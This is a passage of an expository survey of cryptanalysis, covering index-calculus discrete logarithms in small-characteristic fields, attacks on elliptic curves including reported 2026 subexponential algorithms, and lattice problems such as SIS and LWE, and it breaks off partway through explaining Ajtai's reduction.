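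OpenAI has also proved an unconditional lower bound on the size of circuits with three layers of gates (an OR of ANDs of ORs). The best bound for an explicit function had been 2^(Ω(√n)) since the 1980s. OpenAI found a function in P that needs larger circuits than that. Nikolai Chukhin soon improved the result, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) raised the bound to 2^(Ω(√(n log n))). Leslie Valiant showed in the 1970s that a three-layer bound well above 2^(n/log log n) would give a superlinear bound for ordinary circuits of logarithmic depth. For a million inputs, with the constants set to one, the exponent in the new bound is about 4,500, and it would have to exceed 230,000 for Valiant's method to apply.

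## How discrete logarithms in small-characteristic fields became easy

Between December 2012 and June 2013, several mathematicians found much faster ways to compute discrete logarithms in a family of finite fields that cryptographers were using. The best attack had run in L(1/3) time since 1984, but by June 2013 it ran in quasi-polynomial time. The mathematicians used no AI, and most of their ideas were elementary.

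### Small characteristic and pairings

For every prime p and positive whole number n, there is a finite field with p^n elements, written GF(p^n). The prime p is its characteristic. If n is 1, the elements are the integers modulo p. Otherwise they are the polynomials of degree below n with coefficients modulo p. To multiply two of them, you multiply the polynomials and take the remainder after dividing by a fixed polynomial of degree n that doesn't factor. Fields such as GF(2^n) and GF(3^n) have small characteristic, because p is tiny compared with the size of the field. Computers handle GF(2^n) well because each element is a string of n bits and addition is XOR.

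Cryptographers lost interest in these fields after 1984, when Don Coppersmith found a faster attack on them, but returned to them to use pairings. A pairing is a function e that maps two points on an elliptic curve to an element of a finite field, with e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab). In 2000 Antoine Joux showed that a pairing lets three people agree on a key with one message each. They publish aP, bP and cP, and the person who knows a raises e(bP, cP) to the power a. The other two do the same with b and c, so all three get e(P, P)^(abc). Cryptographers soon used pairings to build identity-based encryption too.

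Pairings also help attackers. Someone who sees P and xP can compute e(P, P) and e(xP, P) = e(P, P)^x, then try to solve for x in the finite field, where better algorithms exist. After this attack appeared in 1993, cryptographers rejected supersingular curves, a special class for which elements of that field are only a few times longer than the curve's coordinates. But a pairing is practical only if the field is fairly small, which made these curves convenient. *Breaking '128-bit Secure' Supersingular Binary Curves* (Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel, 2014) recounts how designers came to accept a subexponential attack as long as the field was large enough, and used Coppersmith's algorithm to estimate how large it had to be.

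### Index calculus

Coppersmith's attack and all the later ones are forms of index calculus, which finds discrete logarithms by factoring elements into small known pieces. Suppose Eve wants to find an x such that 2^x leaves remainder 31 when divided by 83. The powers of 2 run through all 82 nonzero remainders before repeating, so she can work with exponents modulo 82.

1. She chooses a factor base of small primes, here 2, 3 and 5.
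2. She computes powers of 2 and keeps those that factor over this base. For example, 2^7 leaves 45 = 3² × 5, and 2^17 leaves 15 = 3 × 5. These are her relations.
3. She rewrites the relations as linear equations, 2·log 3 + log 5 = 7 and log 3 + log 5 = 17. Subtracting gives log 3 = −10, which is 72 modulo 82. Then log 5 = 17 − 72 = −55, which is 27.
4. She multiplies 31 by powers of 2 until the result factors too. She finds that 31 × 2^4 leaves 81 = 3^4, so log 31 = 4 × 72 − 4 = 284, which is 38 modulo 82. The answer is x = 38.

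In GF(p^n), polynomials of low degree that don't factor any further take the place of the small primes. (Points on an elliptic curve have no obvious factorisation of this kind, which is why curves could use much shorter keys.)

An element is smooth if all its factors are in the factor base. A larger base makes smooth elements more common, but Eve then has to find more relations and solve a larger system of equations. Leonard Adleman analysed the basic method in 1979 and found that it takes time L(1/2) with the best choice of base size.

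To do better, Eve needs to factor polynomials of lower degree. The probability that a random polynomial of degree m is smooth, meaning that all its factors have degree b or less, is roughly u^(−u), where u = m/b. With m = 1,000 and b = 50, that is about one in 10^26. If each relation instead needed two polynomials of degree 200 to be smooth, Eve would succeed about once in 65,000 tries. Coppersmith found a way to get relations from two lower-degree polynomials like these. When coefficients are modulo 2, (u + v)² = u² + v², so squaring a polynomial only doubles its exponents. He repeatedly squared a low-degree polynomial until its exponents passed n, then replaced X^n with a polynomial of much lower degree. Both sides of the resulting equation had degree about n^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, which reduced the running time to L(1/3).

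The exponent stayed there for almost thirty years. Researchers generalised the method and lowered the constant c in the L-notation. It fell from about 1.53 to 1.44 in 2006 for some fields, and Joux reached 1.26 in December 2012.

### Polynomials that are smooth by construction

The advance of 2013 was to stop waiting for smooth polynomials to turn up by chance. Every element a of the field GF(q) satisfies a^q = a, so

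X^q − X = the product of (X − a) over all a in GF(q).

For example, X^5 − X has high degree but factors completely into linear polynomials modulo 5: X^5 − X = X(X − 1)(X − 2)(X − 3)(X − 4).

To exploit this, Eve writes her field as polynomials of degree below k, with coefficients in GF(q²) and with q about as large as k. Any small-characteristic field fits inside a somewhat larger one of this form. She chooses the representation so that X^q = h₀(X)/h₁(X), where h₀ and h₁ have degree at most 2. Then, in the identity above, she replaces X with (aX + b)/(cX + d), for some a, b, c and d in GF(q²), and clears the denominators:

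The polynomial (aX + b)^q (cX + d) − (aX + b)(cX + d)^q is a constant times a product of at most q + 1 linear polynomials.

Raising a sum to the power q is the same as raising each term to that power and adding the results, so (aX + b)^q = a^q·X^q + b^q. Eve replaces X^q with h₀/h₁, and the left side becomes a polynomial of degree at most 3, divided by h₁. A random cubic splits into linear factors about one time in six. Whenever it does, she has a relation between linear polynomials and h₁.

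If q = 32, there are 32,800 essentially different ways to choose a, b, c and d, so she can expect about 5,500 relations among only about 1,000 unknown logarithms. A random polynomial of degree 33 would split into linear factors about once in 10^37 tries.

Faruk Göloğlu and three colleagues found a method essentially equivalent to Joux's at almost the same time. Under plausible assumptions, finding the logarithms of the factor base now took polynomial time, so the slow step was writing the target element as a product of factor-base elements. In *A New Index Calculus Algorithm with Complexity L(1/4+o(1)) in Small Characteristic*, Joux combined the new relations with a new method for breaking up low-degree polynomials. His method became slower as the degree rose, while the older method became faster, and the best combination of the two took L(1/4) time.

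### Halving the degree

In June 2013, Barbulescu, Gaudry and colleagues used the same identity for this last stage too, in *A quasi-polynomial algorithm for discrete logarithm in finite fields of small characteristic*. Suppose Eve wants the logarithm of a polynomial P of degree D.

1. She puts P in place of X in the equation above. The right side becomes a product of polynomials of the form P + v, with v in GF(q²). The left side shrinks to degree at most 3D.
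2. She keeps the equation if every factor on the left has degree D/2 or less. This happens with a probability that doesn't shrink as the field grows.
3. After collecting about q² such equations, she combines them so that every P + v cancels except P itself. That expresses log P in terms of logarithms of polynomials of at most half the degree.
4. She does the same to each of those polynomials, until only linear ones remain.

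She gets from degree 1,000 to linear polynomials in ten rounds. Each step can replace one polynomial with on the order of q²D new ones, so the total is at most about (q²k)^(log k). Since q and k are polynomial in the bit length n, this bound is n^(O(log n)).

Barbulescu and colleagues tried a step on a small field, with q = k = 53. For a polynomial of degree 10, about 3.9 per cent of the matrices they tried gave an equation whose left side had no factor above degree 6. They got the 2,810 equations they needed from fewer than half of the 148,930 available choices of matrix.

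Their analysis assumed that suitable h₀ and h₁ exist, that the left sides are smooth as often as random polynomials, and that the equations are independent enough to solve. Qi Cheng, Daqing Wan and Jincheng Zhuang soon found exceptions. The polynomial h₁X^q − h₀ can have factors besides the one that defines the field, and the method can't break up those factors. Both groups found ways around the problem.

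Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel found a second quasi-polynomial algorithm, which needs no assumptions about smoothness. A polynomial of degree 2d splits into d quadratics over a larger field. They write one of these quadratics in terms of at most q + 2 linear polynomials over that field, then multiply each linear polynomial by its conjugates to get polynomials of degree at most d over the original field. Their 2018 paper, *On the discrete logarithm problem in finite fields of fixed characteristic*, uses this method to prove that for every prime p there are infinitely many fields GF(p^n) where discrete logarithms take quasi-polynomial time. For the other fields, they still had to assume that suitable h₀ and h₁ exist.

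Kleinjung and Wesolowski (2019) removed that condition in *Discrete logarithms in quasi-polynomial time in finite fields of fixed characteristic*. They proved that an algorithm can compute discrete logarithms in any field GF(p^n) in expected time (pn)^(2·log₂ n + O(1)). *Regev's reduction as a candidate quantum algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem* (May 2026) still listed their bound as the classical running time for small characteristic. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 25, Google's AI system Cogentic proved a bound just below quasi-polynomial. Barbulescu and colleagues had suggested a similar improvement in 2013, but it relied on a further unproved assumption. Nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm.

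### The records

*Indiscreet logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic* (Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel, 2016) lists the record computations up to 2014. The table shows a selection of these and adds the 2019 record.

| Date | Field size in bits | Characteristic | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 127 | 2 | L(1/3) |
| 1992 | 401 | 2 | L(1/3) |
| 2005 | 613 | 2 | L(1/3) |
| 2012 | 923 | 3 | L(1/3) |
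| 11 February 2013 | 1,778 | 2 | L(1/4) |
| 22 March 2013 | 4,080 | 2 | L(1/4) |
| 11 April 2013 | 6,120 | 2 | L(1/4) |
| 31 January 2014 | 9,234 | 2 | L(1/4) |
| 28 May 2019 | 30,750 | 2 | Quasi-polynomial descent |

These gains didn't come from bigger computers. *Solving a 6120-bit DLP on a Desktop Computer* (Göloğlu, Granger and colleagues, 2013) reports that the 6,120-bit computation took one processor core one month. The 30,750-bit computation took about 2,900 core-years, which *Computation of a 30750-Bit Binary Field Discrete Logarithm* (Granger, Kleinjung and colleagues, 2020) compares with about 3,100 core-years for a discrete logarithm modulo a 795-bit prime. For similar effort, the binary field could have almost 39 times as many bits as the prime.

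But the team chose the number 30,750 to suit the attack. It equals 3 × 10 × (2^10 + 1), which gives the field a symmetry that cut the factor base from about a billion elements to 349,185. All the 2013 records in the table used fields with similar symmetries, which the fields in proposed cryptosystems lacked, so for a while it was unclear whether those systems were in danger.

### Curves sold as 128-bit secure

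In 2013, Gora Adj, Alfred Menezes and two colleagues studied whether the new algorithms weakened two curves intended for 128-bit security. The first was a popular supersingular curve with coordinates in GF(2^1223), whose pairing led to a field four times as long, of 4,892 bits. They suggested that the new algorithms did not weaken it. The second was a genus-two curve, a more complicated kind of curve, over GF(2^367), whose pairing led to a field of 4,404 bits. They estimated that this curve provided no more than 94.6 bits of security.

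Both estimates were far too high. In early 2014 Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel found a representation that allows a smaller q, which reduces the computation needed for the attack, and they kept as much of the work as possible in small fields. They estimated the first curve's security at about 59 bits. Breaking it would take about 2^40 seconds on one core, or 35,000 core-years, which a large organisation could manage. They broke the second curve in 52,240 core-hours, or about six core-years. They needed only L(1/4) techniques for both results. By 2016 they wrote that their quasi-polynomial descent had lowered the first curve's security much further.

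Pairing-based cryptography survived by moving to curves over large prime fields. Designers could in principle have stayed in small characteristic by using longer keys, but quasi-polynomial attacks make this very inefficient. One later encryption proposal used a binary field of about 16,000 bits for 80-bit security and one of 4 million bits for 128-bit security. Granger and colleagues thought these sizes were far larger than security required and the resulting schemes were prohibitively slow.

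### Why prime fields escaped

The original Diffie-Hellman system uses the integers modulo a large prime, so n = 1. Kleinjung and Wesolowski's bound then becomes p^(O(1)), which is useless because trying every exponent takes only about p steps.

The method fails in GF(p) because it needs a small field inside the large one, and GF(p) contains no smaller field. The corresponding identity, for X^p − X, has p factors, one for each element of the field, so just writing it out would take too long. Eve also has no polynomials to work with. She can treat the elements as whole numbers and look for ones with only small prime factors, but nobody knows a comparable family of whole numbers that are guaranteed to be smooth and also give useful relations. The number field sieve makes the numbers smaller, as Coppersmith did with polynomials, but still depends on chance for them to be smooth.

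The advantage fades gradually between the two extremes. If p grows as L(a) for some a below 1/3, the algorithm of Barbulescu and colleagues also takes about L(a) time, which is still faster than the older methods. Once p grows faster than L(1/3), the number field sieve takes less time. Granger and colleagues expected faster algorithms for prime fields to need fundamentally new ideas.

### Warning signs

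There were reasons to doubt small-characteristic fields before 2013. Coppersmith reached L(1/3) for binary fields in 1984, and nobody matched this for prime fields until the number field sieve in 1993. *The quasi-polynomial algorithm*, a set of slides by Barbulescu, notes that small characteristic had seemed much weaker than large characteristic or factoring, and that cryptographers had abandoned it until pairings made it attractive again. Coppersmith's attack also used algebra that prime fields lack, and there was more of that algebra to use, such as the textbook factorisation of X^q − X. In 2012, before any of the new ideas, Takuya Hayashi and colleagues set the 923-bit record by using an L(1/3) method to break a pairing system over GF(3^97).

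From 1993 to 2012, the best attacks on both small-characteristic and prime fields ran in L(1/3), so the exponents alone did not indicate that small-characteristic fields would become easy. Granger and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons why nobody found the new methods sooner. One is that researchers had less reason to study small characteristic once cryptographers had moved away from it. The other is that researchers estimated running times by assuming that the polynomials in their relations were no smoother than random ones. Under that assumption, the two kinds of field look about equally hard, so there seemed to be little point in looking for smoother polynomials.

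## Elliptic curves: weak classes, failed attacks and a new general algorithm

Elliptic-curve keys can be short because index calculus never seemed to work on curves. *ECC in Practice*, a course chapter, rates a 256-bit curve as about as secure as a 3,072-bit RSA modulus. Until October 2026, nobody could beat the standard attack on curves over prime fields, except in a few weak classes that designers know how to avoid.

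### The problem and Pollard's rho

The points of a curve y² = x³ + ax + b over GF(p), together with an extra point O that acts as zero, form a group. To add (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), you find the slope λ of the line through them. The sum is (x₃, y₃), where x₃ = λ² − x₁ − x₂ and y₃ = λ(x₁ − x₃) − y₁. Doubling a point uses the slope of the tangent instead, and the negative of (x, y) is (x, −y).

The elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem is to find k, given points P and Q = kP. For example, the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 has 19 points, and all of them are multiples of P = (5, 1). The first few are 2P = (6, 3), 3P = (10, 6) and 4P = (3, 1). Suppose Eve wants to find k for Q = (0, 6).

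Pollard's rho, which John Pollard published in 1978, computes combinations uP + vQ until two are equal. Eve might find that 2P + 4Q and 4P + Q are both (13, 10). Then 3Q = 2P, so k is 2/3 modulo 19, which is 7.

In a group of N points, Eve usually has to try about √N combinations before two give the same point, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. To avoid storing every point, she lets each one determine the next combination. Two sequences that reach the same point then pass through the same points from there on, so she can detect the match by comparing only occasional points. When N has 256 bits, √N is about 2^128. For Ed25519, a popular signature scheme whose group has about 2^252 points, the work is 2^126, according to ecdlp.live.

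Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that no algorithm can do much better if it only adds and compares points and N is prime. A faster attack has to use the coordinates. (If N has only small prime factors, Eve can find k modulo each of them and combine the answers, so standard curves have a group whose size is a prime, or a prime times a very small number.)

### Three weak classes

**Small embedding degree.** In 1993 Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone published an attack that uses a pairing to move the problem into a finite field GF(p^d). The pairing's values form a subgroup of size N among the field's p^d − 1 nonzero elements, so N must divide p^d − 1. The embedding degree d is the smallest number for which it does.

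For the curve with 19 points, d is 9. Eve would have to move the problem from a group of 19 points to a field of about 119 billion elements, which doesn't help her. But a supersingular curve over a large prime field has p + 1 points, so N divides p² − 1 and d is at most 2. A 256-bit curve of this kind leads to a 512-bit field, where index calculus is practical. Razvan Barbulescu and three colleagues computed discrete logarithms in a 529-bit field GF(p²) in 2014.

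**Anomalous curves** have exactly p points over GF(p). Since p never divides p^d − 1, the pairing attack doesn't work on them, and Atsuko Miyaji had proposed them as a defence against it. In the late 1990s Nigel Smart, Igor Semaev, and Takakazu Satoh with Kiyomichi Araki independently found that they are the weakest curves.

The attack lifts the points to the p-adic numbers, which extend the integers modulo p to the integers modulo p², p³ and so on. Working modulo p² is enough. For example, the curve y² = x³ + 5 modulo 7 has seven points, including P = (3, 2) and Q = (6, 5).

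1. Eve chooses a curve modulo 49 that agrees with the original modulo 7, such as y² = x³ + 7x + 5. (The more obvious choice, without the 7x, happens to give 0 for both points in step 3.)
2. She lifts P to P′ = (3, 2) and Q to Q′ = (6, 19), which lie on the new curve, and computes 6P′ = (45, 33) and 6Q′ = (27, 9).
3. For each point, she divides the change in x by the change in y. For P′ she gets (45 − 3)/(33 − 2), which is 14 modulo 49. For Q′ she gets (27 − 6)/(9 − 19), which is 42.
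4. The ratio is k = 42/14 = 3, and indeed Q = 3P.

The numbers in step 3 represent the points 7P′ and 7Q′, which both reduce to O modulo 7. Adding points that reduce to O amounts to adding the multiples of 7 that represent them. The point Q′ − 3P′ also reduces to O, so a multiple of 7 represents it. The number for 7(Q′ − 3P′) is 7 times that multiple, which is zero modulo 49. So the number for 7Q′ must be three times the number for 7P′, modulo 49.

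The same method works for any p, and the number of steps grows only linearly with the bit length of p. On a 256-bit anomalous curve, Eve needs several hundred point additions and doublings instead of 2^128.

**Some curves over extension fields.** An element of GF(q^n) is a list of n elements of GF(q), so Eve can rewrite one equation over the large field as n equations over the small one. The curve then becomes an n-dimensional object over GF(q). In 1998 Gerhard Frey suggested looking inside this object for another curve with a higher genus (a measure of how complicated a curve is). This technique is called Weil descent. Polynomials over GF(q) describe the elements of the new curve's group, and these polynomials factor into smaller ones, so index calculus works there.

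The attack succeeds only if the new genus isn't too large. Michael Jacobson, Menezes and Andreas Stein used it to solve a problem on a curve over GF(2^124) by moving the problem to a curve of genus 31 over a field with 16 elements. When the exponent n in GF(2^n) is prime, the only smaller field available is GF(2). Menezes and Minghua Qu showed that the best-known form of the attack fails for every prime n from 160 to 600.

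A designer can check a curve for all these weaknesses before publishing it, but not for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. P-256 uses a prime field, which contains no smaller field, and its number of points is a prime different from p. Its embedding degree is about 4 × 10^76, so no computer could store one element of the field the pairing leads to. SEC 1, an industry standard, rejects any curve with N = p or an embedding degree below 100, and the standard binary curves all use prime exponents. Random curves over large prime fields almost always pass these tests. The chance that one is anomalous is roughly 1/√p, or one in 2^128 for a 256-bit p.

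### No small primes among the points

Victor Miller proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, at about the same time as Neal Koblitz, and already doubted that index calculus would work on curves. Index calculus modulo p relies on the fact that a number modulo p is also an ordinary whole number, which Eve can try to factor into small primes. The natural counterpart for an elliptic curve is to lift the curve to the rational numbers and use points with short coordinates in place of the small primes.

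There are too few such points. On the curve y² = x³ − 2 over the rationals, if P = (3, 5), then the x-coordinate of 2P is 129/100, that of 3P is 164323/29241, and that of 4P is 2340922881/58675600. The numerators for P through 4P have 1, 3, 6 and 10 digits, and the number of digits grows with the square of the multiple. The millionth multiple would have coordinates with hundreds of billions of digits. By comparison, there are 78,498 primes below a million. Eve also has no good way to lift a given point to a rational point on a curve she has already chosen.

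In 1998 Joseph Silverman proposed choosing the points first. He called his method xedni calculus, which is "index" spelled backwards.

1. Eve takes up to nine combinations of P and Q, and lifts each to a point with rational coordinates.
2. She finds a cubic curve over the rationals that passes through all the lifted points and matches the original curve modulo p. A general cubic has enough coefficients to pass through any nine points.
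3. If the lifted points satisfy a relation, such as 2R₁ − R₂ + 3R₃ = O, the same relation holds modulo p and usually reveals k.

Points chosen this way are normally independent, so there is no relation to find. Silverman added conditions modulo small primes, hoping to make relations more common. Koblitz noticed that a variant of the method would also have threatened RSA and DSA if it had worked.

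Jacobson, Koblitz, Silverman, Stein and Edlyn Teske published a refutation in 2000. Under a standard conjecture about rational points, if the lifted points satisfy any relation, they satisfy one whose coefficients are below a bound that doesn't depend on p. That leaves a fixed number of possible relations, and random combinations of P and Q satisfy any particular one with probability about 1/p. Eve's chance of success is therefore at most a constant divided by p, so apart from the constant, she would do about as well by guessing k.

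### Summation polynomials

Semaev found a way to avoid lifting in 2004. His summation polynomials describe when points add up to O using only their x-coordinates. For three points on y² = x³ + ax + b, the polynomial is

(x₁ − x₂)²x₃² − 2((x₁ + x₂)(x₁x₂ + a) + 2b)x₃ + (x₁x₂ − a)² − 4b(x₁ + x₂).

The polynomial is zero exactly when points with these x-coordinates sum to O for some choice of signs. On the curve modulo 17, the points P, 2P and 3P have x-coordinates 5, 6 and 10, and P + 2P − 3P = O. At these x-coordinates the polynomial equals −6,324, which is −372 × 17 and therefore zero modulo 17.

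This gives Eve a factor base without using rational numbers. She picks some m and takes the points whose x-coordinate is below p^(1/m). To write a point R as a sum of m of them, she needs to solve one polynomial equation modulo p, of degree 2^(m−1) in each of its m unknowns, with all the unknowns small. The usual algebraic methods can solve polynomial equations over a field, but over a prime field they have no good way to express that the unknowns must be small.

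Over GF(q^n), Eve can take the points whose x-coordinate lies in GF(q). This algebraic condition lets her split the equation into n equations in n unknowns over GF(q). *On the discrete logarithm problem in elliptic curves*, by Claus Diem, uses this idea to prove that subexponential attacks exist on some curves. The problem takes expected time (q^n)^(o(1)) if n grows without limit but more slowly than log q. For one sequence of fields, the paper proves a much better bound of exp(O((log Q)^(2/3))), where Q is the size of the field. Neither theorem applies to prime fields, because they have n = 1.

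Binary fields with prime exponents fall between these cases. They have no useful smaller field, but Eve can choose x-coordinates from a set closed under XOR and turn the problem into equations over single bits. *New algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves* (Semaev, 2015) reduces the problem to a system of cubic equations and estimates a running time of 2^(c√(n ln n)) over GF(2^n), with c about 1.69. With no other factors, that would be about 2^102 steps for the standard 571-bit binary curve, where Pollard's rho takes about 2^285.

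The estimate depends on how hard the equations are to solve. Eve's software multiplies them by various terms and looks for combinations in which the highest terms cancel. The amount of computation rises steeply with the degree it has to reach. Semaev assumed that this degree stays close to the first one at which an unexpected cancellation appears, which would keep it at 4 or below for any n. His experiments supported this, but they covered systems far smaller than those for a curve used in practice. Ming-Deh Huang, Michiel Kosters and Sze Ling Yeo soon gave reasons to doubt the assumption, and nobody has used the method to solve a problem at a key size used in practice.

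Whether a subexponential algorithm existed was still disputed for binary curves, and no general one was known for curves over prime fields. In 1997 Certicom, a company that sold elliptic-curve cryptography, offered prizes for solving instances of the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem (ECDLP), and its challenge document had a section headed "Is there a subexponential-time algorithm for ECDLP?" *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (October 2026) still reported that no general counterpart of index calculus was known for elliptic curves.

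### The Bochum algorithm

OpenAI published its proof refuting ETH on October 26. Akshima, Eike Kiltz and six colleagues in Bochum dated their preprint, *A Subexponential Time Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm*, October 28, according to the reference list of *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026). kjfriedo reported that the algorithm runs in expected time 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))) for curves over b-bit prime fields in general and doesn't require any special property that a designer could avoid when choosing a curve.

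If Eve wrote out the whole computation of kP as a formula and used the October algorithms to search for k, the attack would be far slower than trying every k. Computing kP takes about b doublings, and each one requires several multiplications of b-bit numbers, so the formula would need well over b² variables. To gain anything, she needs a description whose size is almost proportional to b.

The Bochum algorithm uses OpenAI's counting method, according to 菅野. The sharpest form of that method, like Anthropic's algorithm, contracts a network, which means multiplying numbers attached to the network's nodes and adding up the products. In Strassle and Subercaseaux's version, each wire between nodes carries one bit, and a node's number, or weight, depends on the bits on its wires. If each node has weight 1 when its bits pass a test and 0 otherwise, the total is the number of bit settings that pass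 every test.

Contracting a network with s wires takes 2^(O(s/√log s)) steps. The theorem is useful here because this bound depends on the number of wires and hardly at all on the work inside a node. Under the conditions in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026), a node can have up to about s^(9/10) wires, and computing one of its weights can take 2^(O(s^(9/10))) steps, so a single node can check a large piece of arithmetic.

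This matters most for multiplication. The usual fast method, the Fourier transform, passes the data through about log b rounds of very simple operations, so its circuit has on the order of b log b wires. The extra factor of log b would cancel the whole gain of √log b. With large nodes, two rounds are enough, and the number of wires is proportional to b. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with prompting from Nigel Smart, constructs a linear-size network of this kind for the multiplications in lattice cryptography.

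Adding points also requires a division to find the slope. A network can avoid the division by having separate wires for the slope and checking their value with a multiplication. For (5, 1) and (6, 3), the slope 2 is correct because 2 × (6 − 5) = 3 − 1. Checking the sum of two points then takes three multiplications modulo p, and checking a sum of m points takes O(mb) wires.

Combining such a network with index calculus gives exactly the exponent that the Bochum group announced.

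1. Eve's factor base consists of the points whose x-coordinates have at most b/m bits. There are about 2^(b/m) of them.
2. She picks a random combination R = uP + vQ and counts the ways to write it as a sum of m points from the factor base. About one R in m! has such a sum. Each count takes 2^(O(mb/√log b)) steps, and she finds the points themselves by fixing one bit at a time and counting again.
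3. When she has about 2^(b/m) relations, she solves them as linear equations in about 2^(2b/m) steps, which gives her k.

菅野 also describes a separate preprint by Kaarelson, built on Anthropic's counting method. The preprint's November 1 version added a theorem that reaches subexponential time by letting a parameter m grow. Raising m shrinks the factor base but makes every count slower. The two effects balance when m is about (log b)^(1/4), and both exponents are then proportional to b/(log b)^(1/4). The fourth root combines two square roots, one from the contraction theorem and one from balancing the two effects.

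Semaev's 2004 plan had stalled at step 2 because nobody could find the small unknowns much faster than by trying combinations of them. The October algorithms find them provably faster, though only for enormous b. In this three-step method, solving the linear equations alone takes fewer operations than Pollard's rho only if m is at least 5. If the hidden constants are 1, (log b)^(1/4) reaches 5 when b is 2^625.

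### The deterministic version

The Bochum and Kaarelson algorithms both make random choices. On November 24, Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren of Zhejiang University submitted a paper to the cryptography archive ePrint (2026/3020) with a subexponential algorithm that makes no random choices. The algorithm doesn't depend on the generalised Riemann hypothesis or any unproved estimate of how often numbers are smooth, both common assumptions in this field.

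The theorem assumes that OpenAI's construction for contracting networks works as Liu and colleagues require. They wrote that the proof assistant Lean had checked all their theorems and lemmas, but 菅野 found no published proof that covers them all.

Neither the Bochum paper nor the Zhejiang paper estimates how much computation an attack on P-256 would take. The constants in the contraction theorem are part of what makes this hard to estimate. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, Dias and Lima found that OpenAI's proof does not guarantee any gain over exhaustive search unless the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. A better proof could lower that threshold, and 菅野 leaves open whether a different way of counting would speed up the Zhejiang algorithm. Cook (2026) discusses rumours of an attack on 256-bit curves in *Cryptography rumors are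 getting more specific*, but such an attack would need a much faster algorithm than either preprint offers.

### Special structure and faster search

Each attack on a weak class of curves gets its large speedup from one special property. The attack on anomalous curves takes only a few hundred steps because such a curve has p points, and it doesn't work on a curve with p + 2 points. Designers could therefore avoid these attacks by choosing other curves, without slower encryption or longer keys. That wouldn't stop the Bochum algorithm, which needs only a short test for whether points add up correctly, because any curve practical for encryption has such a test. On curves over prime fields, the only defence would be longer keys, if the attack ever became fast enough to require them.

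The same counting method also works for factoring. Rousseau (2026) wrote *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^(o(1))* less than a day after the refutations of ETH appeared, and supplied a Lean proof of about 35,000 lines. The algorithm counts the divisors of N that begin with given bits to find the smallest prime factor piece by piece. The best earlier bound for factoring without random choices was N^(1/5+o(1)). The new algorithm doesn't help attackers, because the number field sieve exploits smooth numbers and is far faster in practice. Nobody has found anything like smooth numbers on elliptic curves over prime fields, so a slight improvement in general search was enough to produce the first subexponential attack there.

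## Lattice problems: what worst-case reductions guarantee

NP-hardness didn't protect the Merkle-Hellman knapsack, because it concerns only the hardest instances and Bob's keys produced easier ones. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found a lattice problem without this weakness. He proved that any algorithm that solves random instances of it could be used to solve every instance of another lattice problem, including the hardest.

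Discrete logarithms have a similar property within a single group. Eve can turn any h = g^x into a random instance by multiplying it by a random power of g, so no exponent is much harder to find than a random one. This guarantee is weaker than Ajtai's theorem, which covers every lattice, because discrete logarithms may be easy throughout the group, as they are on anomalous curves.

### Short vectors

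A lattice is the set of points you can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a set of vectors, called a basis. One example is the set of whole-number pairs (x, y) for which 7x − y is a multiple of 50. The vectors (29, 3) and (51, 7) form a basis of this lattice, and so do the much shorter (7, −1) and (1, 7). Getting from a long basis to a short one takes only a few steps in two dimensions like this, but nobody knows a practical way to do it in many hundreds of dimensions.

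The shortest vector problem (SVP) is to find the shortest nonzero vector of a lattice, given some basis. Cryptography relies on approximate versions, which allow an error factor γ:

- Approximate SVP asks for a nonzero lattice vector at most γ times as long as the shortest.
- GapSVP asks whether the shortest vector has length at most d or more than γd, for a given d.
- SIVP asks for n independent vectors in an n-dimensional lattice, the longest of them at most γ times as long as it has to be.

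These problems get easier as γ grows. The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, runs in polynomial time and always achieves a factor of about 2^(n/2) for approximate SVP. Later methods do somewhat better, but Aaronson writes in *That IACR preprint* that the best factor known in polynomial time is still exponential in n, even for quantum computers.

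### SIS and LWE

Ajtai's random problem is now called **short integer solution (SIS)**. Eve gets m random vectors, each a list of n numbers modulo q. She has to find small integer coefficients, not all zero, that make the combination of the vectors zero modulo q. If the coefficients could be large, she could find them by Gaussian elimination.

SIS gives a hash function. A string of m bits picks out some of the vectors, and their sum is the hash. Anyone who finds two strings with the same hash can subtract one from the other to get a SIS solution with coefficients −1, 0 and 1.

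For learning with errors (LWE), suppose Bob's secret is (12, 45) modulo 97, and he publishes three approximate equations:

- 31·s₁ + 5·s₂ ≈ 16
- 8·s₁ + 60·s₂ ≈ 79
- 50·s₁ + 23·s₂ ≈ 84

The exact values are 15, 80 and 83, so each equation is off by one. If Eve ignores the errors and solves the first two equations, she gets (64, 72), which is far from the secret. Her answer gives 6 in the third equation instead of 84, so she can tell it is wrong. With three equations she could try every combination of errors, but with 512 equations and errors of −1, 0 or 1 there would be 3^512 combinations.

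Alice can use the equations to send Bob a bit. She adds the first and third to get 81·s₁ + 28·s₂ ≈ 3. To send a 0, she sends this sum. To send a 1, she first adds 48, about half the modulus, to the right side, which changes the 3 to 51. Bob works out that the left side is exactly 1. He reads 3 as a 0 because it is close to 1, and 51 as a 1 because it is far from 1.

Eve's task is a lattice problem. The triples that exact equations can produce, together with every triple that differs from one of them by multiples of 97, form a three-dimensional lattice. The lattice contains (15, 80, 83), and Eve has to find that point given the nearby point (16, 79, 84).

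### Ajtai's reduction

If Eve has a program that solves random SIS instances, she can use it to find short vectors in any lattice, even one an opponent chose to be as hard as possible. The lattice above, with q = 10, shows how.

1. She takes some long lattice vectors as the edges of a box, here (100, 0) and (0, 100). She divides each edge into q parts, which gives q^n cells.
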